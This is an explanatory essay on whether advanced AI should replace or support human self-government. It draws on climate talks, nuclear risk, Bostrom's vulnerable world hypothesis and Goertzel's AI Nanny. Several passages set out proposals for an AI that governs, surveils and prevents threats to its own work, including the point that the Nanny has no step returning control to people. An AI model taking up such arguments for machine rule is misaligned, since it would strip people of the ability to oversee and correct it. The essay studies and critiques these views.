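# Whether Advanced AI Replaces or Supports Human Self-Government

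## What is being asked, and the ideas the debate uses

Some dangers, such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, shrink only if many countries act together. A sufficiently capable AI might do some of the work that governments, treaties and courts have left undone, either by helping the people who run those institutions or by making the institutions unnecessary. Heads of AI companies, their critics and political theorists disagree about which outcome to want, which to expect, and whether waiting for either one does harm.

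A government might want the world to cut greenhouse gas emissions but doubt, with reason, that this will happen in time. On 22 November 2026 the annual UN climate summit, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, without an overall agreement. The nearly 200 countries at these summits decide by consensus, so a single one can block a text. According to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026), the European Union, Panama and a number of island states rejected a draft that left out fossil fuels, and a late compromise with a veiled reference to phasing them out also failed. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that delegates did settle 36 agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation. But a month earlier the UN Environment Programme had found that national climate plans would deliver at most a third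 of the emissions cuts needed by 2035, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

The government can keep pressing for agreements, or it can wait, on the theory that AI will soon yield energy technology so good that nobody needs persuading. Shah (2026), in *Five Facts You Need To Know*, quotes Anne Olhoff, who helped write the UN assessment, as holding that the world can still reach the Paris goals if countries go beyond their most ambitious targets. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to recommending the wait in September 2026, when he told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI", while granting that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. Noah Gordon quotes him critically in *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (Jacobin, 2026).

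The UN estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, so a world that waited ten years for an invention would risk roughly 0.2°C of extra warming if it never came. Governments that press for agreements spend money, use up diplomatic favours and lose votes, and some of that would prove unnecessary if the invention did come. Most governments will do some of both, and they can also use AI in the negotiations. People disagree about how to balance waiting and negotiating, and about how many of the decisions humans should keep making themselves.

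### Self-governance, advanced AI and existential risk

Self-governance means that people make, enforce and revise their common rules through institutions accountable to them. In *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*, the political economist Vlad Tarko defines it as a community's capacity to live under rules of its own choice and to produce results that most members find desirable. An arrangement can meet one condition without the other. The Antalya summit more or less met the condition about choice, since no country had to accept a text it rejected, but it did badly on results. A benevolent occupying army that ran excellent hospitals would do well on results but fail the condition about choice. Much of the quarrel over AI concerns how much choice to give up for better results, or the reverse.

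The difficulty is older than computers. Tarko cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who asked how members of an association can make decisions that bind everyone and still govern themselves. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, replied that citizens should be co-producers of rules rather than a government's customers. For example, farmers in Valencia, Spain, have long shared irrigation water under customary rules, and a Water Court has settled their disputes since the Middle Ages. Its rulings have no legal force, yet farmers almost always follow them, according to *Climate negotiations*, a chapter of CORE Econ's online economics textbook. When communities like this punish rule-breakers, the penalty comes from other users or from officials accountable to those users, a recurring feature in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring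 institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a list based on Elinor Ostrom's research.

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. It includes superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AI companies more often use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree on its meaning. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and his test is whether the system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, contrasts this with a more commercial standard, under which AGI need only do economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. A system that fails Hassabis's test could still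 count as advanced AI and be capable enough for most of this debate, since drafting a treaty or running a power grid does not require making discoveries like Einstein's.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) separated such risks from global disasters that humanity could endure, such as moderate global warming. So global warming, the standard example of failed cooperation, may not be an existential risk. Bostrom's list of ways that humanity might end included all-out nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence. A permanent regime, human or machine, would also meet the definition if it closed off most of humanity's potential, even if nobody died.

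Two more terms divide the total by source. Background risk, which some writers call state risk, is existential risk from sources other than AI, and it builds up every year until something removes it. Transition risk is the one-off risk of catastrophe when people introduce advanced AI. Much of this risk comes from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend.

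### A collective action problem in numbers

Bostrom observes that lower existential risk is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it, whoever provides it, and markets may supply too little of it. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would gain if all did. The philosopher Garrett Cullity uses "collective action problem" for a wider family of conflicts, and in *The Free Rider Problem* he calls this kind a free rider problem.

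Suppose ten equal countries are each deciding whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 4 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. Each cut therefore gives the world a net gain of 6 units but leaves the country that makes it 3 units worse off. The table shows one country's payoff, and its last column is used later.

| Other countries that cut | It does not cut | It cuts, at a cost of 4 | It cuts, at a cost of 0.5 |
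|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.5 |

If cutting costs a country 4 units, it is 3 units better off not cutting, whatever the others do. If all ten countries reason this way, none of them cuts, and each ends with 0 units when it could have had 6, even though none has made a mistake or lacks information. In a coordination problem, by contrast, the parties share an interest but fail to achieve it because they lack information, like two friends who want to meet but go to different cathedrals.

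Real climate politics may have a different structure. CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem* describes two alternatives for a pair of large countries. If both care about fairness, each may prefer joint cuts to any other outcome, and then the only obstacle is the suspicion that the other will not follow. If unchecked warming would be ruinous, each would rather cut alone than have nobody cut, but each holds out in the hope that the other will go first. Better information could greatly reduce suspicion, but it would do much less to stop countries from holding out. Cullity adds that nations suffer the consequences of their own emissions because they persist. Individuals mostly escape theirs, because the old and rich emit now and the younger and future poor bear most of the harm. No deal among today's emitters would make them better off, so he calls the problem among individuals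 worse than a collective action problem.

### Three things AI could do about a shared problem

AI could make the problem so cheap to solve that little agreement is needed. In the example, the cost of a cut would have to fall below 1, the benefit a country gets from its own cut. At a cost of 0.5, a country gains by cutting no matter what the others do, as the last column shows, so the dilemma is gone. At a cost of 2, a country still gains 1 unit by leaving the work to others. If clean energy is cheaper than coal, cutting saves money, so a country would switch even if it cared nothing for the climate. CORE Econ points out that renewable energy is already the cheapest option in some regions. Cheaper clean energy is less of an incentive for a country that depends on selling oil. Lower costs also do little about nuclear weapons, because each side wants the other's restraint, which no product can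 supply.

AI could instead help people reach and keep agreements. Cutting would still cost 4, but the terms of an agreement could make it worthwhile. The ten countries could sign a treaty that fines any member more than 3 units for failing to cut, which would make cutting the better choice. Or each country could promise to cut only as long as all the others do. A country that broke its promise would then drop from 6 to 0 instead of rising to 9, because the other nine would stop cutting too. Both arrangements require terms that all ten governments will accept and a reliable way to detect cheating. AI systems might forecast how each proposal would affect each country, search for packages that all could sign, or spot hidden emissions in satellite images. Cheap technology and agreement can also reinforce each other. When governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that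 destroy the ozone layer, well-developed substitutes were available. CORE Econ gives this as part of the reason that treaty did better than climate talks have.

AI could instead decide and enforce in people's place, by setting each country's cut, detecting violations and levying the fine. The payoffs would be the same as under the treaty, but who chose the fine and who can repeal it would differ, which a payoff table wouldn't show. Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for such an arrangement, with a human ruler, in 1651. He reasoned that people who fear one another all do better under a power strong enough to punish whoever attacks. He then concluded that this power must be undivided and unlimited. Cullity writes that political scientists have mostly resisted that conclusion, because unlimited power includes the power to persecute opponents and so makes the struggle to hold it more dangerous.

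"Replace" and "support" mean different things in each of these cases. A battery that is cheaper than coal replaces the need for a climate treaty, but not the parliament, which still has to decide where the power lines go. In treaty-making, replacement would mean that AI systems negotiate and governments sign whatever results, while support would mean that diplomats use AI forecasts but do the bargaining themselves. When AI both decides and enforces, it literally replaces self-government, because the power to make rules has moved from people to AI. But AI enforcement can also support self-government, as when a machine levies fines under a rule that people wrote and can repeal.

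Much of the dispute comes from confusing these. Hassabis told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough, and he named new energy technology as the remedy. Objections to government by machine do not apply to that proposal. (He also called for international standards on how companies build and use AI, which would require collective action.) Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they cite AI's scientific discoveries as a reason to trust it with political decisions. An AI's discovery of a new material is weak evidence that ten rival governments would accept its ruling on who must cut emissions first.

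### The three views

The substitution view is that advanced AI is needed to do what human institutions cannot do in time. Its supporters expect cooperation on the largest dangers to come too late or not at all, and they consider delay in building AI a danger itself. Some want AI only for its inventions, while others would also let it make decisions.

The responsibility critique is that presenting AI as the solution shifts responsibility from human institutions to machines and the firms that own them. These critics see the obstacles as political, a matter of who pays and who gives something up. They call the hope for a technical fix "solutionism", meaning the treatment of a political or social problem as a technical one that the right tool will solve.

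The support view is that AI should make human institutions more capable while people still make the decisions. People who hold this view accept that current institutions fall short, and want to use AI to inform, speed up and check those institutions' work.

### The six questions that divide them

1. Would building advanced AI lower total existential risk? It might remove some background risk, and it brings transition risk with it, so the answer turns on the size of each and on what a slower, more careful approach would cost.
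2. How badly have institutions done? The case for a substitute is only as strong as the case that the existing arrangements have failed and will go on failing.
3. Can AI produce agreement as well as inventions? If it cannot, it may do a great deal about energy and very little about arms races.
4. Does hope for an AI solution weaken effort now? Economists speak of moral hazard when people take less care because they expect someone to rescue them from the consequences. Whether governments or voters behave this way about AI is a matter of fact.
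5. Does help turn into control? Officials who formally keep a decision may come to approve whatever the system recommends, and the support view depends on their not doing so.
6. Would rule by a reliable AI be legitimate? Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well. Someone could grant that a machine would govern better than any parliament and still deny that it may.

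## The case that AI is needed because human institutions are failing

People who hold the substitution view seldom argue for it from start to finish. Most of them defend one or two steps and take the rest for granted. The full argument runs:

1. Technologies that could cause a global catastrophe will persist, and people will invent more of them.
2. Human institutions make serious mistakes more often than such technologies allow.
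3. No reform will make those institutions reliable enough in time.
4. Advanced AI could do what the institutions cannot.
5. So forgoing advanced AI, or delaying it for long, is itself dangerous.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but it does not show that anyone should build advanced AI. A patient in danger can still be right to refuse an operation that is riskier than the illness. Bostrom compares the two risks in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. Supporters also interpret the fourth premise differently. Some want AI only for its inventions, while others want it to govern.

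### Climate targets and "the cavalry"

Hassabis defends the premise that reform will come too late, at least for climate change. He made the point more broadly in his 2025 interview with TIME, saying he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He likened AI to the cavalry and added, "I think we need the cavalry today." He has in mind inventions such as fusion power, better batteries, new superconductors and cures for disease. If energy cost almost nothing, desalination plants could end water shortages, and he expects that people would have less to fight over if there were less scarcity. He granted that some people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with that.

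In the same interview, Hassabis said that international standards and cooperation on AI, among companies and researchers as well as countries, keep him up at night. He thought then that AGI might be five to ten years away, so he wanted governments to cooperate on AI within about a decade, though he did not expect them to do the same on climate. These positions are compatible because only a few countries and companies build the most capable systems, whereas every country burns fossil fuels, so an AI agreement needs fewer signatures. But those few are rivals, and Hassabis himself cited a more dangerous world when Perrigo asked about Google's sale of DeepMind's AI to militaries, which the company had once pledged not to allow. He also promises the benefits only if people build AI correctly. If that takes international standards, AI can make up for failed cooperation on other problems only if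 countries cooperate on AI.

Perrigo then asked whether AGI would weaken democracy, since citizens could no longer put pressure on a state by withholding their labour. Hassabis replied that democracy is no panacea and that "maybe there's something better". He said the world would need a new political philosophy, but did not say that the better system would be rule by AI.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has cited the failure of institutions as a reason not to limit AI. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports that an interviewer at a US think tank asked him in 2024 whether the world could meet both AI's energy demand and its climate goals. Schmidt answered that the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI and still have the problem. This bet raises emissions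 at first. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres would emit 2.5 billion tons of carbon through 2030, about three times what they would emit without generative AI. Expecting to miss the goals is also a weak reason to stop trying, since missing them by less would mean less warming.

Someone can fear losing AI's benefits without giving up on human institutions. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, warns that hampering AI might block the tools people need against asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and the collapse of supply chains or power grids. He points out that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design vaccines. Yet Kaplan wants governments to test and approve the most powerful systems, so he expects institutions to work, and he doubts that superintelligence is a meaningful idea.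 His vaccine example leaves out a difference in speed, since an attacker needs to release a virus only once, while defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

### Nuclear war and the search for an exit

Some supporters of the substitution view start with nuclear war because it might leave governments no chance to do better, whereas a decade of failure on climate still would. They argue that lesser crises add to this risk. A financial collapse, a famine or a border dispute would not end civilisation, but each makes war between great powers more likely, and such a war can turn nuclear.

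Institutions could be too unreliable even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of nuclear war were a steady 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be about 45%, so the record so far cannot rule out a risk that high. The chance of avoiding one for a century would be about 37%. If the risk instead started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 82%.

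Much therefore depends on whether the risk would shrink without AI, which some call organic stabilisation. One reason to expect this is that rich societies get their wealth more from skills and technology than from land, which makes conquest less profitable. Another is that trade gives elites in different countries a stake in peace. The trend looked good from 1991 until the mid-2010s. After that, Xi Jinping replaced China's collective leadership with personal rule, Russia went to war in Ukraine, and North Korea built up its arsenal. People who want a technological rescue conclude that progress is too fragile to rely on if a few leaders can undo it within a decade. But the same history also gives some reason for hope, because relations between the great powers improved for some twenty-five years without AI.

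These supporters want an AI that would govern, or at least advise governments so well that they followed it. In their view, it would devise better policies than people can and predict the effects more accurately. Because it is not human, it would favour no nation or class. Countries that took its advice would pull ahead, giving the others a reason to follow. Such an AI's neutrality is doubtful, however, because a company in a particular country would train it and choose its aims. Its ability to bring peace is also doubtful, since two rivals with excellent advisers could still run an arms race.

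Some of these supporters rate AI as a smaller danger than nuclear war, partly because astronomers see no sign of life elsewhere in the galaxy. They reason that if AIs often destroyed the civilisations that built them, those AIs would still exist and would be spreading through space, whereas a nuclear war would leave nothing to spread. However, a simpler possible explanation for the lack of signs is that intelligent life is very rare.

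Supporters also challenge anyone who would ban advanced AI to name another way to escape the nuclear danger. One answer is to create new institutions, such as better voting methods or governments guided by prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. People who favour this answer admit the new institutions may come too late if AI arrives soon. Some of them would accept another decade of nuclear risk to allow ten more years of research on controlling AI, because they consider AI the greater threat.

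### The urn of inventions

The next dangerous technology may not be as hard to make as nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

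He illustrates this by imagining a different history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb that uses it requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could try to keep the secret, but other physicists would soon rediscover it. Governments could ban glass and seize batteries, but people would hide some. Of the millions of people able to destroy a city, a few hundred probably would, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

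The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
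- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential risk. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

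A civilisation could be vulnerable in four ways, and they call for different protection.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country, with global governance to deal with states that refuse |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | Global governance |
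| Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, in some cases with stronger policing |
| A technology has a hidden danger that its users do not foresee | A physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution, if less cautious people do not then go ahead |

Bostrom considers two other remedies and finds both limited. The first is to stop inventing, but a complete halt would be unrealistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. The second, which he favours, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This works only if researchers can tell something about a technology's effects before they develop it. The more they can foresee, the less the world has to rely on policing how people use the technology afterwards.

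The other remedy is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or thousands. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halving a number moves it by 0.3 of a step. If the uncertainty covers three to six steps, halving makes a difference in only 5 to 10% of cases.

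That leaves preventive policing and global governance. In its extreme form, preventive policing would require everyone to wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would classify the wearer's actions and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. Bostrom gives the device the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag" and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. Global governance would require a body able to forbid any state to use a devastating technology and to enforce the ban. Bostrom writes that such a body would make the problem of the nuclear first strike trivial, since it could order every country to disarm and could send inspectors.

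Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that institutions will improve when they have to. During the Cold War both superpowers knew they might be annihilated, and the arms race cost well over ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Negotiations on a new danger could take just as long, while a blogger might publish instructions for a weapon within days of the discovery that made it possible. A surveillance system would take years to build, so it would have to exist before the discovery.

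Bostrom's argument supports the premises that dangers will multiply and that existing institutions are too weak for them, but it gives much less support to the premise that AI could take over. The remedies are powers that institutions would hold, and a world federation with human inspectors could hold them. So could a single superpower strong enough to impose its will, which Bostrom says would be enough even if its rule were not fully legitimate. In his paper, AI monitors the camera feeds. It is also a possible black ball, because developers racing to build superintelligence might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing their lead. He does not propose that AI should govern. An argument from his hypothesis to an AI ruler needs the further premise that people could not create these powers in time or could not be trusted with them.

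He also does not conclude that the world should create them. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a bad world government might last forever because nobody could show that an alternative worked better. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, complains that people often misread Bostrom on this point. The reader says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone invents a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions. That is slightly too narrow, since Bostrom also writes that any general ability to deal with easily made weapons would require worldwide surveillance in real time. But he leaves open whether the protection would be worth the drawbacks.

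### From a world authority to an AI guardian

Bostrom's earlier idea of a "singleton" shows how a world authority and an AI ruler came to seem interchangeable. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, but it could let countries run their own affairs within limits. It could also solve coordination problems that rival states cannot. Under this definition, the agency could be an elected world government, a dictator or a machine.

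Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, favors a superintelligence over human institutions in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He argues that competition makes people sacrifice things they all value, because anyone who refuses loses to someone who does not. In his view, governments and companies cannot stop this because they are competing too, and only a superintelligence that shared human values and that no rival could threaten could end it. His argument is weakest on how such an AI would come about, because AI companies also compete, and one that takes extra time to get the values right may lose to one that does not.

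The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) warned in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that people greatly overestimate how well they understand AI. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes Yudkowsky's plan as building a "Friendly AI" before anything else. It would be far more intelligent than people and would keep goals friendly to them however often it rewrote itself. So Yudkowsky accepts that AI could close the gap left by failing institutions, but only if its makers first solve the very hard problem of keeping its goals friendly.

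Ben Goertzel, who also works on AI, thought that problem far beyond current science. He proposed something smaller, an "AI Nanny" that would protect humanity from itself for a while. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its makers would give it fixed goals:

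- to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of basic goods
- to prevent any technology that threatened its work
- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
- to listen when thoughtful people said that it had misunderstood its goals
- to leave those goals alone, and not to increase its own intelligence rapidly
- to hand over control of the world within 200 years.

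Goertzel comes closest to defending the whole argument. He holds that nobody can halt technology, that causing great damage takes ever less money and skill, and that people are losing the ability to monitor what others are developing. He considers government regulators too slow and unsophisticated to keep up. He thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a reliably friendly superintelligence, so it could come first. He gives the nanny a time limit because he thinks a permanent brake on technology would be undesirable.

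Goertzel's AI nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, and his list includes no step at which people take control back, although the name suggests a guardian who leaves when the children have grown up. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a version that would hold off superintelligence forever.

One objection Goertzel answered was that installing the nanny would take a world government. He replied that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. The second route weakens the premise that institutions cannot reform in time, because governments that could agree on this could probably agree on much else. Agreeing once may be easier than agreeing every year for a century, but the governments would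 have to make the largest transfer of power in history at the first attempt.

Goertzel answered the complaint that the scheme is odious by saying that government is odious too, and necessary for the same reasons. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny took charge. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that the nanny is the easier project. According to *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the proposal, they argued that making a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI. If they are right, building a nanny first would give people little extra time to solve those problems. Others have since suggested using narrow AI, which does only specific tasks, to police the world and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Narrow AI would be easier to control, but the result would still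 be a surveillance state.

### Invention, government and how often people make the argument

Hassabis, Schmidt and Kaplan want AI for what it could invent, while Goertzel, Alexander and those who see AI as the way out of the nuclear age want it to govern. If AI fails to deliver fusion power, the world will have lost years, but parliaments and treaties will still exist. But if an AI that controls the robots and the cameras has bad aims, people may have no way to remove it. Those who want AI to govern also have to prove more, because they must show that its rule would be legitimate as well as reliable.

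The general idea that AI will save humanity from other dangers is fairly common among people who are optimistic about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from Lex Fridman Podcast episodes from 2018 to 2026. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic. The paper grouped the optimists' reasoning into 38 mechanisms, and "Superintelligent AI solves existential threats for humanity" tied for third most common, with six arguments from five speakers. The most common, with ten arguments, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. The guests all appeared on a single podcast, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

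In the version that Koçak and colleagues reconstruct, the speakers list dangers and then say AI can remove them, without arguing that institutions have failed. That argument is more prominent among the pessimists. Their second most common mechanism, with eleven arguments from ten speakers, is that technology gains power faster than people gain the wisdom and oversight to manage it. Those speakers largely accept that institutions cannot keep up, and they count AI among the technologies outpacing those institutions.

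## The case that hoping for AI shifts responsibility away from institutions

Most critics of the substitution view agree that governments have done badly on climate change and arms control. They object to the hope that AI will do the work instead, and they often run four claims together:

- The hope misdescribes the problem. People already have remedies and disagree about who should pay for them.
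- People who expect a rescue make less effort.
- Nobody has to answer for what a machine decides.
- Those who own the machine gain power.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true without the others. A publicly owned AI that set every country's emissions would leave nobody accountable for its decisions, but it would not enrich a company. A firm that patented cheap fusion could become very powerful even if its reactors solved the climate problem and it was clear who was legally responsible when one broke down.

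| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed problem | Countries refuse a remedy that works because of who would pay or lose | Countries that had held out adopt a cheaper remedy without a new agreement |
| Less effort | Governments or voters who come to expect an AI solution do less than similar ones who do not | They do as much as before, or more |
| No accountability | People harmed by a decision can find nobody able to explain it, compensate them or reverse it | A court, parliament or electorate can punish whoever used the system and overturn the decision |
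| Power for owners | Governments give AI firms money or exemptions because of the promised rescue, and cannot easily take them back | Governments can regulate the firms, change suppliers or run the systems themselves |

### From the technological fix to solutionism

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defended technical remedies for social problems in his 1966 essay *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* He used "social engineering" to mean getting people to behave differently through persuasion, education or law. He thought this was slow and unreliable because so many people have to change. A "technological fix" does not require them to change their habits. For example, engineers can build safer cars if drivers will not take care, and desalination plants can supply more water to people who will not save it.

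Weinberg even counted the hydrogen bomb as something close to a technological fix for war. It had made a major war so plainly ruinous that governments would avoid one, even though they had not become more peaceful. Some people now want AI to rescue the world from the hydrogen bomb. Weinberg conceded that technological fixes often leave the cause of a problem in place and create new problems. He thought technology would give reformers more options and more time, but would not replace social engineering.

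The writer Evgeny Morozov made the opposing case in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which popularised the word "solutionism". One of his examples is a kitchen bin with a camera in the lid, which posts pictures of a household's rubbish on Facebook so friends can judge its recycling. The bin might well increase recycling, but Morozov worried that people would recycle for points and approval, and stop thinking about waste as citizens. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, gives a newer example, the belief that AI tutors can fix unequal schooling.

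Weinberg thought it was an advantage that a technological fix works without anyone changing their mind, but Morozov thought this was dangerous because people who never have to argue about a problem never decide what they want. Both can be right about different problems. If cars could not crash, few people would miss the public debate about seat belts. But a school system has to decide what children should learn before anyone can say whether an AI tutor has improved their education.

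### When a fix works

Technology has solved some problems that people called political. In the mid-1960s the monsoon failed twice in India, and the country depended on American grain. Many people thought that only land reform or far fewer births could prevent mass hunger. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve worldwide in the 1970s.

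By then the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry much more grain. India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted never came, although landlords kept most of their land and the population continued to grow.

This also took work by the Indian government, which had to import the seed, guarantee farmers a price, and make fertiliser and irrigation affordable. Farmers with irrigated land benefited first, and people too poor to buy food stayed hungry. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he called the success temporary and said it had given humanity a breathing space. His view is close to Weinberg's point about buying time.

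Conflicting interests are therefore not enough to show that AI is useless against a problem. In the earlier example of ten countries, the conflict disappeared once each country gained more from its own emissions cut than the cut cost. A critic also has to show that no likely invention would lower the cost that far, or that the parties are fighting over something no invention can supply, such as the other side's disarmament.

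### Would a superintelligence have anything to discover?

The draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, written for a book on AI ethics, argues that problems such as poverty and global warming seem intractable partly because solving them requires coordination on a huge scale. Many parties who habitually pursue their short-term interests would all have to act differently. A superintelligence would therefore need a plan that works, that everyone finds morally acceptable, and that people can carry out in time with the resources they have, and such a plan may not exist.

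The chapter also divides possible superintelligences into two kinds. One would have every mental ability to the highest possible degree. Nobody knows how to build it, and it might need so much computing time that its answer to climate change would arrive too late. The other would be better than people only at certain things. Engineers might build that kind sooner, but they would have to guess which abilities the problem requires and could leave out one that mattered. To explore strategies that people had missed, this kind of AI would also need the freedom to set its own goals, and it might choose ones that were bad for people.

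This reasoning works better against relying on AI to negotiate than against relying on it to invent. Indian farmers planted better wheat without first needing a plan that everyone on Earth found morally acceptable. The chapter grants that a superintelligence might find a cheap and easy remedy for climate change, but considers this too unlikely to justify more emissions now. It even says that the attempt itself could cause human extinction. That is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's forecast that data centres will produce about 1% of the world's emissions through 2030. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the danger from warming would come from other sources.

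Some critics say people must agree among themselves before any machine can help. An AI can pursue human values only if someone tells it which ones, and people disagree about that. They also disagree about facts, and AI-generated disinformation makes this worse. An AI that served the richest 1% would threaten everyone else even if it did exactly what its owners wanted.

These critics are right that somebody has to choose the aims, but people do not have to settle every disagreement first. Voting and courts exist because people need decisions before they agree. Governments agreed on a list of ozone-destroying chemicals and a timetable for phasing them out without sharing a vision of a good society.

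### Forecasts of failure and excuses for it

It is more comfortable to imagine a machine resolving climate politics than to raise the tax on petrol. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer at University College Cork, extends this worry to work and software. People may see little point in reorganising the workplace if work may soon be obsolete, or in fixing biased software now if a superintelligence might one day overcome human prejudice. O'Sullivan regards these as ordinary political problems that people could solve today.

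Supporters can reply that describing an institution's weakness does not excuse it. A doctor who expects a patient to keep smoking can prescribe blood pressure medication without approving of the habit. Hassabis expected climate cooperation to come too late and still called for international standards on AI. But a forecast of failure is harder to excuse when the forecaster can affect the result. Schmidt argued against limiting AI because he expected the world to miss its climate goals, but leaving AI unrestricted would make those goals harder to meet.

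Supporters can also say that people should pursue reform and AI together. A government can both tax carbon and pay for fusion research, which need different skills. But reform and AI compete for public money and politicians' time, and data centres compete with homes and factories for electricity.

Some enthusiasts say that AI will not be enough. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the abundance he expects in the 2030s. Altman writes that with plentiful intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. If he is right, AI makes better institutions more valuable.

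None of this shows whether people who expect AI to rescue them do less. An executive's quotation can show that the excuse is available, but only experiments or comparisons between governments could show that anyone acts on it. The causation could also be reversed, with people turning to AI because they have already given up on politics.

### Who should choose the risks

Researchers can also narrow the choices that governments consider. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the study of existential risk from the inside. When Cremer and Kemp circulated an earlier version in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs:

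- transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond the present human form, for example through much longer lives or enhanced minds
- total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it
- strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations people should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

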